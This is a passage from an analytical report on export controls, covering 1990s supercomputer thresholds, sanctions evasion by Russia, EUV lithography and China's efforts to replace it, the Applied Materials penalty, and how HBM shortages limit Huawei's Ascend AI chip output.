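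The hardest quantity to estimate was *U*. Goodman and colleagues listed what makes a computer hard to control: small size, a low starting price, large numbers in use, sales through dealers, easy upgrades and an active second-hand market. Silicon Graphics' Challenge series had most of these features. Customers could buy a basic version below the threshold for a few hundred thousand dollars or less, then add processors without telling the manufacturer. Several thousand were already in use, and companies' estimates of how many machines they could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. As a rule of thumb, Goodman and colleagues treated such a model as uncontrollable two years after it first shipped, when owners began to resell it.

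GAO criticized this reasoning in its 1998 report. It found no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and no estimate of what controlling them would cost. It also found that American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the world market. Their few rivals were in Japan, Germany and Britain, which had similar controls, so countries such as China could not easily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere without restrictions.

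GAO was right that the study offered little measurement to support its main number. But GAO's evidence about who made the computers did not address the study's argument, which was about what happens to them after the first sale. Ephedrine also had few producers, but that did little to help control it once it was widely sold in pharmacies.

### What happened after the 1996 relaxation

The government adopted the study's upper figure, 7,000 MTOPS, as the threshold for civilian buyers. For military buyers it set 2,000 MTOPS, well inside the range described in the study as uncontrollable, and GAO reported that officials could not explain how they had chosen that figure. Computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997, and exporters now had to judge for themselves whether a Russian or Chinese customer was military.

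Some exporters judged their buyers badly, or did not try to judge them. GAO counted 17 American computers that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty over illegal exports and paid the maximum fine, $8.5 million. After two years of talks, Russia moved the machines to a commercial computing centre in the same town. A Hong Kong distributor for another American company, Sun Microsystems, sold a computer without a licence to a Chinese military research institute in Changsha. That computer went back to the United States in 1997.

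American officials were supposed to inspect exported computers in person, but China allowed no visits until 1998. By January 2002 the backlog was about 700 inspections, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, though some of those computers were no longer advanced enough to need controls. GAO noted that even a completed inspection can confirm where a computer is but not what it is calculating.

### Clusters of ordinary machines

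India had already found a way around the threshold. It bought an American Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting in the 1980s, but the security conditions kept most Indian scientists from using it. Annoyed by this and by the price of foreign machines, Indian engineers wired together commercial processors. In 1992 they introduced the Param 8600, which used 64 of them, and by 1995 more than 30 Param systems were in use in India and abroad, including in Russia.

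Anyone with a network could do something similar by linking ordinary workstations into a cluster. Goodman and colleagues admitted that most clusters were uncontrollable, but they left clusters out of *L* because the slow links between machines made them a poor substitute on many tasks. Clusters do well when each machine can work alone, as in image analysis, but badly when the machines must constantly exchange results, as in weather prediction.

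Five years later, that exception had made the rule ineffective. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reported that people had used readily available parts to build clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, while the threshold for China and Russia was 28,000. The White House had chosen that threshold because manufacturers expected to sell an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 within months, so the control was trailing the market. A mass-market chip due that autumn was rated at 6,100, so the combined ratings of five chips would exceed the threshold.

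Experts at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand, so a determined buyer still needed some extra time and skill to get around the controls. But Los Alamos also said that the skill to build clusters existed worldwide, including in China and India. One Indian centre that advertised its own cluster design was already on the American list of buyers who might divert goods to weapons programmes.

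MTOPS were also failing as a measure. Experts convened by the Defense Department in 1997 had found that a computer's real performance could differ from its official rating by a factor of two. The formula depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly data moved between memory and processor. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with "weighted teraflops", trillions of operations per second adjusted for the type of processor. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the White House had still not set out all the military uses of the computers it was releasing from control, as Congress had required since 1998. GAO had made a similar complaint in 2000, when the White House discussed 22 of the 172 military applications listed in the government's own study.

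Current controls on AI chips avoid part of this problem. The 1990s controls applied to whole computers, which buyers could assemble from uncontrolled parts. Today's controls apply to the chips themselves, so linking the best AI chips into a cluster doesn't get around the rules. Buyers can still link a larger number of slower, permitted chips, though how much performance they lose depends on the quality of the connections between the chips. Chips also have to be physically shipped across borders, unlike the encryption software that the US government was trying to restrict in the 1990s.

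### Russia after 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and others restricted exports of 50 types of "common high priority" goods that Russia's arms industry needs, including processors, bearings and machine tools. These restrictions are the largest recent test of controls on goods that factories all over the world make and use.

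Early studies of export controls on Russia were discouraging. Bruegel (2024), a think tank in Brussels, found that Russia's imports of battlefield goods had surged since mid-2022 and were close to their pre-invasion level. *Challenges of export controls enforcement* (2024), from the KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv, counted more than $22 billion of components critical to Russia's military industry in the first ten months of 2023. It also examined almost 2,800 foreign parts from destroyed or captured Russian equipment. bne IntelliNews reported that almost half of the controlled imports in those ten months were goods made for companies from the countries that had imposed the controls.

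By contrast, the same institute's later *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026, first edition) found that imports of the 50 types of goods fell by more than half in value for an extended period, even though Russia needed far more of them to fight a war.

The conflict probably comes largely from the data. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, and the unofficial customs records researchers had used became incomplete after 2023. The 2026 study relies instead on what other countries report selling to Russia. Those countries have reason to hide such sales, and the United Arab Emirates, a known transit point, reports nothing at this level of detail. Risinger and colleagues accept that they systematically undercount evasion, so the fall of more than half that they found is best read as the largest plausible effect.

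### Routes and prices

China's share of the reported trade rose from 25–30% before the war to at least 75%. Before the invasion, however, Russia bought most of its highest-priority chips from the Netherlands. It seems to have stockpiled them, as its monthly purchases there jumped from about $20 million to $63 million in December 2021. Hong Kong then became the main source, probably by reselling Western products at a markup, but its sales barely matched what the Netherlands alone had supplied.

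Other routes opened and closed quickly. India sold Russia between $1 million and $10 million a month of one group of electronics in 2023, and $137 million in August 2024. In July 2024 a senior US Treasury official had reportedly warned Indian banks about financing such trade, and by September monthly sales had fallen to $7 million. The United States was using its power over international payments to enforce a control on goods. This method is much harder to use against China, and resale through larger hubs is almost impossible to detect, because the countries that impose the controls send so many of these goods to China and Hong Kong that the amount Russia needs is too small to notice in the total, as a bomb's worth of plutonium is in Rokkasho's accounts.

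Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in the second edition of the *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, measured what Russia pays. They define the premium as

premium = (price Russia pays ÷ price other buyers pay) − 1

By 2025 Russia was paying China about four times what China's other customers paid, a premium of about 300%. Russia's average premium over world prices, across all its suppliers, stayed below 50% for most of the war. These figures can both be true because they use different baselines. For example, if China sells a part to Russia for $4 and to others for $1, while buyers elsewhere pay $3 on average, Russia's premium is 300% over China's other customers and 33% over the world price.

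These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Risinger and Hilgenstock do not claim that the controls caused the premiums, and Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021, perhaps because it ordered better versions. The overall premium also seems to have shrunk recently.

### Did the controls fail?

Western parts in the wreckage of Russian missiles are evidence that the controls did not stop Russia from making them. Defenders of the controls argue that Russia's imports should be compared with what it would have bought freely during the war, which is surely more than it bought in peacetime. That is a good argument about quantities, and it means that even imports close to the pre-war level would count as some reduction.

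The argument from cost is weaker. If controlled parts make up 10% of the cost of a missile, a 50% premium on those parts raises the missile's cost by 5%, and a 300% premium raises it by 30%. A government at war will pay either increase. The delay was also short, since Chinese supplies were already recovering by late 2022.

The effect of the controls depended mostly on whether anyone outside the coalition made a good enough replacement. Machine tools are the only group on the list that Russia now imports more of than before the invasion. Most used to come from the countries that imposed the controls, and Russia now buys Chinese ones at about four times the price China's other customers pay. Risinger and colleagues conclude that Russia found no Chinese substitute for the most sensitive chips and still depends on a reduced supply of Western ones.

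## Lithography machines and other chipmaking tools

The extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the patterns on the most advanced chips, is the hardest chipmaking tool to replace. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes it.

### How an EUV machine prints a chip

A chip starts as part of a silicon disc, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive coating. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto the coating. Other tools then etch the pattern into the surface or deposit new material on it, and the factory repeats the process for dozens of layers. Finer patterns fit more transistors on a chip. The finest pattern that a single exposure can print is

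smallest half-pitch = *k*₁ × *λ* / *NA*

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, and *λ* is the wavelength of the light. *NA*, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor *k*₁ depends on the rest of the process and can't fall below 0.25.

The older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV), uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises *NA* to 1.35 and lowers the limit to about 36 nanometres. Standard EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light and have an *NA* of 0.33, so their limit is about 10 nanometres.

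Light with such a short wavelength is hard to make and steer. A generator fires about 50,000 drops of molten tin a second into a vacuum chamber, where a laser hits each drop twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine must use a vacuum and mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so about 3% is left after ten reflections. The light bounces off a patterned mirror called the mask, and other mirrors then shrink the image onto the wafer, which moves in step with the mask.

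ASML needed nearly two decades to perfect its EUV machine before commercial use began in 2019, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*. Its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon, which still make DUV machines, gave up on EUV. A new competitor would also have to match ASML's suppliers, above all the German firms Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, and Trumpf, which makes the lasers. ASML owns Cymer, the American company behind the light source.

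An EUV machine costs about $250 million and weighs around 180 tons. ASML sells roughly 40 to 50 a year, and the few hundred in existence are in the factories of a handful of companies. The milling machines that Toshiba Machine sold to the Soviet Union were even heavier, and a false description on a form was enough to get them out of Japan. A false description would work less well for an EUV machine, because ASML's engineers assemble each one at the buyer's factory and help keep it running. ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to China.

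### Concentration on one scale

Akimitsu calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for many layers of the AI supply chain, using data as of July 2026. These are the main results outside minerals.

| Layer | Largest share | Index | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (one provider) | about 1,150 | Traffic through one service, OpenRouter |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | Revenue, in place of installed computing power |
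| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | Market research |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | Market research |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | Market research on one type of packaging |
| EUV machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | ASML is the only maker |

Akimitsu labels each figure as measured, derived, modelled or a proxy, so readers can tell official statistics from stand-ins. The figure for models is one of the weakest because it relies on data from OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many companies' models. That data leaves out people who use a company's own app. Cloud revenue is also an imperfect guide to who has the chips, since a company can own many and rent out few. The packaging score is just TSMC's 90% share squared.

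Any product with a single maker scores 10,000 by definition, so EUV's score depends on treating EUV machines as a market of their own. Five firms sell 70% of all chipmaking equipment, and with equal shares they would contribute only 5 × 0.14² × 10,000 = 980 points to the score for that wider market. The narrower market makes more sense here, because an etching tool can't replace a lithography machine. But Akimitsu also assumes that chipmakers can't work around EUV, and Chinese factories have partly done so.

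### Printing finer lines with older machines

A factory can print finer lines than a single DUV exposure allows by exposing the same layer several times, a method called multiple patterning. It prints every second line, then shifts the pattern and prints the lines in between. In theory, two exposures bring the 36-nanometre limit down to 18, and four bring it to 9, slightly below the limit for a single EUV exposure. The US order against the toolmaker Applied Materials describes SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, as producing chips down to the "7-nanometre" generation. (The number is a label for the generation and doesn't measure any particular part of the chip.)

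With multiple patterning, a layer that needs four exposures occupies a lithography machine for about four times as long as a layer that needs one, so the factory needs more machines for the same output. The exposures also have to line up to within a few nanometres, and each extra step is another chance to ruin a chip. If each step left 99% of chips intact, 82% (0.99²⁰) would work after 20 steps, but only 55% would after 60. These numbers are illustrative, as SMIC does not publish its yields.

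Factories can replace some of the extra exposures with extra etching and deposition. This suits China, whose toolmakers are much better at etching and deposition than at lithography. A state that can accept expensive chips can therefore use DUV instead of EUV, though DUV becomes a worse substitute with each new generation of chips.

### China's own lithography machines

China has imported hundreds of immersion DUV machines from the Netherlands, according to the Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), which argues for tighter controls. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that China has also begun to make its own. Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company in Shanghai, is leading the work, with about five machines planned for 2026 and roughly 20 for 2027. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking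 tool roadmaps examined*, compares China's five a year with ASML's 130. The Chinese machines still need testing, and analysts at JP Morgan Chase noted that making a few is much easier than making machines that work reliably over thousands of production runs.

China's EUV project is further from production. In December 2025, a Reuters investigation carried in Daily Sabah's *Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips* (2025) reported that a Shenzhen laboratory had completed a prototype early that year. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. They worked under false names and used parts from older ASML machines, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025). The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor.

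Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* reports that the Chinese government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. The biggest difficulty is matching Zeiss's mirrors, because that requires a factory like Zeiss's as well as the experience that former ASML employees could bring.

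The light source is another difficulty. In October 2026 a start-up called Langdao showed one in Shanghai and claimed that 90% of it was Chinese-made (Li, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, 2026). The company's specifications are more than 15 watts of EUV light and over 100 hours of continuous operation (EconoTimes, *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*, 2026). ASML's production machines have sources of 250 watts or more. An exposure at 15 watts would take about 17 times as long as at 250 watts, all else being equal. Langdao's staff estimate that mass production is three to five years away.

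### The Applied Materials case

Most chipmaking tools have more than one supplier, which makes controls on them weaker. Chinese etching and deposition tools are already at or near the level that advanced chips require, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, although they may be slower and China couldn't quickly make enough of them. James reports that Chinese toolmakers now outsell the American firm KLA in etching and deposition, a modest milestone because KLA's main business is inspection equipment.

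A control by one country also gives its companies a strong reason to look for a way around it. In February 2026 Applied Materials, one of the world's largest toolmakers, agreed to pay a $252 million penalty over sales to SMIC of ion implanters, machines that shoot charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. The details are in *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces most controls on dual-use goods.

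Applied Materials had been building this equipment in Massachusetts and shipping it directly to China. In spring 2020, expecting restrictions on some customers, it began planning to finish part of the work in South Korea. That September BIS told the company it needed a licence to sell such equipment to SMIC, and a manager told staff to go into "hyper drive" on Korea. In December BIS put SMIC on its Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which American exports need a licence. Applied Materials applied for licences but also went ahead with the Korean plan. It sent half-finished modules and nearly all the remaining parts to its Korean subsidiary, which assembled and tested them and shipped them to SMIC.

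Between March 2021 and June 2022 the company completed 54 such shipments, worth $118 million. Two further attempts brought the total to 56 violations and $126 million. Its compliance staff had concluded that enough work in Korea would make the equipment a foreign product. They based this on a test from customs law that does not appear in the export rules. BIS describes this as a misunderstanding, and the company admitted the conduct.

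The company's internal messages show it feared that losing the implanter business would cost it $112 million to $150 million a year, and that foreign competitors could quickly supply most of what SMIC bought from it. One manager wrote that SMIC had "several of our competitors knocking on their door". If the company was right about its competitors, strict enforcement would have cost it the sales and delayed SMIC only briefly.

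The penalty was the legal maximum and the second-highest in BIS's history, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). It was twice the value of the goods, but only about 1% of the company's revenue in fiscal 2022, and it came more than three and a half years after the last completed shipment. The equipment was highly traceable afterwards because investigators could reconstruct every sale from company records, but the settlement does not remove it from SMIC's factories.

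### Subsidiaries, servicing and spare parts

The Entity List names individual companies, and Applied Materials kept supplying SMIC affiliates that were not on it. In September 2025 BIS published a rule extending the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. It suspended the rule that November, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the longer suspension to the trade truce with China. For now, a buyer can avoid some restrictions by ordering through an unlisted subsidiary.

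Chinese factories also depend on foreign companies to maintain tools they already own. ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' plants to calibrate machines and replace parts. American firms are barred from servicing tools in China's advanced chip factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are still allowed to, according to ChinaTalk. Restricting this servicing could be a stronger control than blocking sales, since it would affect machines that China bought years ago.

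Estimates of what would happen without this help vary widely. ChinaTalk cites experts who think the tools could stop working within a year, while the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) expects Huawei's existing machines to become obsolete within a few years. ChinaTalk itself doubts that the factories would stop. Most of the engineers who service the tools are Chinese and work for the local offices or contractors of ASML and Tokyo Electron, so Chinese employers could hire them.

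Spare parts would probably be the bigger problem. The laser in a DUV machine wears out, and the replacement usually comes from Cymer or from Gigaphoton in Japan. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might be able to supply one instead, and unauthorised copies of other parts are common in the industry. Small parts are much easier to smuggle than a 180-ton machine. A ban on servicing would therefore work best if it covered the parts makers too, which would require agreement from at least the Netherlands, Japan and the United States.

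### Three governments, three sets of rules

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have not yet agreed on common export controls. The United States restricts exports to China of equipment for making advanced processors and memory, with stricter rules for certain companies and factories. The Netherlands bars EUV exports to China and requires licences for the more advanced immersion DUV machines. Japan has controlled 23 categories of equipment since July 2023, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*. ChinaTalk noted in 2026 that the United States had not substantively updated its tool controls since December 2024. The rule BIS issued in November 2026 mainly concerns remote access to AI chips and the design and fabrication of advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

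Members of both parties in the US Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close the gaps between the allies' rules. It would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China and stop the servicing of restricted tools. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. After that, the United States would apply its own rules to foreign-made machines that contain or depend on American technology. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that an amendment dropped a similar blanket ban on one kind of etching tool.

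The bill could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden have backed the Dutch government's opposition to the bill. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that Europe's controls worked and had no leaks. That only partly addresses the concerns of the bill's American sponsors, who object mainly to sales and servicing that European rules allow.

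Supporters attached the measure to the annual US defence bill, but in December a Democratic senator said the measure was too broad and might have to wait. It could slip into 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The precedent for forcing allies to comply is discouraging. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk expects less resistance this time, because the allies have already accepted some American authority over chip tools and have less at stake than they did in the pipeline.

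### Do tool controls buy time?

The best evidence that export controls slow China's chipmaking comes from EUV machines, which chipmakers outside China have used commercially since 2019. If China's prototype makes its first working chips between 2028 and 2030, that will be nine to eleven years later, and mass production will take longer still. Without the controls, Chinese factories could have bought the machines from ASML. They have kept making advanced chips with DUV machines, but this takes more machine time and creates more opportunities for error.

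ASML argues that the MATCH Act would backfire by speeding up China's own toolmaking, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. ASML has an interest in saying so, since China provides about a fifth of its revenue, but the mechanism is plausible. A Chinese factory that can buy a proven ASML machine has little commercial reason to risk its production on an untested local one. If it can no longer buy from ASML, the local toolmaker gains a customer, which brings it money and experience.

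The timing only weakly supports ASML's view. Aishengna was founded in August 2023, a month after Japan's controls took effect, but it absorbed staff from an older lithography company, SMEE, which had been working on such machines long before the controls. Self-sufficiency in chips is also one of President Xi Jinping's highest priorities, so China would probably fund its toolmakers whatever the Netherlands did. The controls may still have made Chinese factories more willing to use Chinese-made tools.

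The argument that export controls backfire is stronger for DUV than for EUV. China already makes a few immersion DUV machines, so a ban on ASML's would give their maker a captive market. No Chinese EUV machine is on sale yet, so continuing to withhold ASML's creates no such market. Senator Ricketts, one of the MATCH Act's sponsors, gives immersion DUV as an example of equipment that China cannot produce itself (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026), but that description became less accurate in July.

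Twenty-five Chinese machines by the end of 2027 could not replace hundreds of ASML's, so a ban on DUV sales and servicing could do real damage to Chinese chipmaking for a few years, even if it left China with a stronger tool industry in the 2030s. That is a reasonable trade for a government that thinks the next few years of AI development are decisive, but a poor one for a government that expects a long competition. Tool controls limit how many new chips a country can make but do not affect the chips it already has.

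## Chip factories, memory and packaging

An AI chip passes through several companies before anyone can train a model on it, and most of those companies have few competitors. Nvidia sells about 86% of the world's AI chips, according to Akimitsu. TSMC makes them as a foundry, a company that produces chips for other firms to sell. Logic chips do the calculating, and factories in Taiwan produce 92% of the most advanced ones.

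### From wafer to server

The foundry prints many copies of a logic chip on each wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, 70% of dies the size of a smartphone chip (137 square millimetres) work. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies, about the size used in the largest AI chips, would work.

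Logic dies can process data faster than ordinary memory can supply it. Leading AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed right beside the logic. Three companies make essentially all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

Next, advanced packaging joins these parts into one working chip. The packager mounts the logic dies and HBM stacks on a piece of silicon containing thousands of tiny wires. Nvidia's Blackwell chips combine two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. TSMC dominates advanced packaging too. A server maker then builds the finished chips into racks. Nvidia's standard rack connects 72 of them.

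### The scarcest part sets the output

A chipmaker that runs out of memory can't use extra logic dies instead. Suppose it can get *L* logic dies and *H* stacks of HBM in a year and has room to package *P* chips. If each chip needs *a* dies and *b* stacks, the number of chips it can make is

*N* = min(*L*/*a*, *H*/*b*, *P*)

Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. The newest model for work that needs fast memory, the Ascend 950DT, has two logic dies and, in its smaller version, four stacks of HBM. Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese memory makers will supply Huawei with enough HBM for about 240,000 of these chips, which means 960,000 stacks. Huawei does not publish its packaging capacity, so assume that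 it can package a million chips. If all the dies went into the 950DT and Huawei had only Chinese HBM,

*N* = min(1,600,000/2, 960,000/4, 1,000,000) = min(800,000, 240,000, 1,000,000) = 240,000

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's chip output, so more logic dies alone would not raise it. Doubling the HBM supply would double output, and logic dies would not become the limit until Huawei had 3.2 million HBM stacks.

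US controls on HBM, announced in December 2024, were slow to have an effect because Chinese companies stockpiled roughly 13 million stacks before the controls came into force. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of these, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. Huawei's older chips need four or eight stacks each, and about a fifth of the chips fail in packaging. On those assumptions, Huawei had used about 7.6 million stacks by the end of 2025. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more of the Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, so the stockpile should run out in 2026, about two years after the announcement.

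In 2026 even companies that face no export controls can't get all the memory they want. Nvidia takes about half of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by Epoch AI's estimate, yet it is considering versions of its upcoming Rubin Ultra chip with as little as 192 gigabytes of memory, instead of the roughly 1,000 in early reports. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that Huawei raised its quoted price for the 950DT chip by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than $37,000.

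A memory shortage makes export controls easier to enforce in one way, because memory makers can sell everything they produce to permitted customers and so lose little by refusing Chinese ones. But the shortage also raises the price smugglers can charge.

### The chips TSMC made for Huawei

US export controls were supposed to stop TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. The Decoder reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis put Huawei's stockpile at more than 2.9 million TSMC-made dies.

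These estimates count different things. Each Ascend 910C contains two logic dies, so 2.9 million dies would make at most 1.45 million chips. The exact total is uncertain, but engineers who took apart a 910C found TSMC dies inside, along with high-bandwidth memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. If all 2.9 million dies cost $500 million, each cost about $170. A front company could have charged Huawei several times that without making the finished chip unaffordable.

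TSMC printed all of these dies without knowing what they were for. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains how a foundry can be unaware of a chip's purpose. A contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the customer's design file, and it is hard to work out a chip's performance even with the file. The customer can also lie about the design or have another company do the packaging.

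Until 2025, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. At the density SMIC can achieve, a die as large as those in the Ascend 950 would have at most about 45 billion, so on its own it would have stayed below the limit. Two of them in one package would have up to about 90 billion.

### Controlled unless shown otherwise

In January 2025 BIS reversed the burden of proof. A foundry or packager must now presume that any logic chip from a "16/14-nanometre" or more advanced process is a controlled AI chip, which it can't send anywhere without a licence. The foundry knows which process it used, whatever the customer tells it. The wafers that Huawei allegedly bought through Sophgo came from a "7-nanometre" process, so the presumption would have covered them.

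The foundry can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the chip's designer, or if the designer qualifies for temporary "authorized" status. ArentFox Schiff, a law firm, says that an authorized designer can't be in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or have its ultimate parent company there. It must also agree to provide information for the foundry's quarterly reports to BIS. In April 2026 BIS gave designers until the end of the year to apply for full approval. After that, only those that have applied can count as authorized, and only for 180 days.

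Smaller designers without either status could rely on a transistor count instead. The foundry, or one of 24 approved packaging companies, had to confirm that the finished chip had fewer than a set number of transistors, normally 30 billion. Six of the approved packagers are South Korean, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026).

BIS narrowed these exemptions in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. A designer can no longer qualify for an exemption through the transistor count if it or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Such a designer must be approved or authorized. BIS wants to stop a scheme in which Chinese investors set up a company in Southeast Asia, which splits a design into chips below the limit and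 orders them from a foundry in South Korea or Taiwan.

The new restriction works only if the foundry finds out who really owns its customer. A front company in a country outside the list, with well-hidden Chinese owners, could still qualify under the transistor count, but only for fairly small chips, because lying about its owners would not change the number of transistors. The older system had no such limit, since it relied much more on what the customer said.

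This extra security burdens honest small designers, who were the main users of the exemptions. One source reports fears that South Korean foundries and packagers will lose some of their business.

### What China makes instead

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. That is far more than the 240,000 in the worked example, because Huawei also uses foreign HBM and has designed one chip, the 950PR, to work without HBM.

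| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The figures for smuggled memory are the weakest. Epoch AI derived them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung products, and calls the result highly speculative. The figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* on 25 November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM in its chips. Without any Chinese HBM, the total would still be about 1.26 million.

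Huawei's 950PR is a partial substitute. A model first processes the user's whole request, which takes a lot of calculation, then writes its answer piece by piece, which requires reading its weights from memory repeatedly. Slow memory delays the first stage much less than the second, so Huawei built the 950PR for the first stage and reserved its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

All these chips are well behind Nvidia's. The 950DT has memory about as fast as that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, but does only about half as much arithmetic per second. Nvidia's B300 does almost seven times as much low-precision arithmetic as the 950DT. To compare total output, Epoch AI converts every chip into H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Huawei's 1.5 million chips come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, and the 5.9 million that Nvidia will make come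 to 23 million. Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of the range.

Huawei's Chinese rivals need the same scarce inputs. Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, but must compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and for HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese AI computing production. If so, all Chinese chips together would provide about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of Nvidia's output.

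In practice the gap is probably wider, because Huawei's software is less mature. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's. Huawei does better at connecting chips. It planned to ship a system of up to 8,192 chips late in 2026, although distant chips in such a system communicate more slowly than neighbouring ones.

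Price doesn't make up for the difference either. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT costs $20,000 and found that the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. Huawei was quoting more than $37,000 in September, which raises the ratio to above six.

### Is memory or logic the limit?

Memory currently limits production of Huawei's Ascend chips. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates that SMIC can process about 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and Ascend production needs at most 20,000 of them. However, SMIC is slow and wastes many dies. An Ascend chip takes about eight months from the first step to the finished package, compared with about three at TSMC for similar processes, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware. Huawei admitted in September that supply couldn't keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

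Packaging is less of an obstacle for China than TSMC's 90% share suggests. Chinese firms such as JCET have packaged chips for foreign companies for decades, and China can still import many of the tools for the newest methods. TSMC's dominance therefore gives the US government much less power over Huawei than it gives TSMC over Nvidia.

Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with only Chinese HBM into two factors:

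gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM

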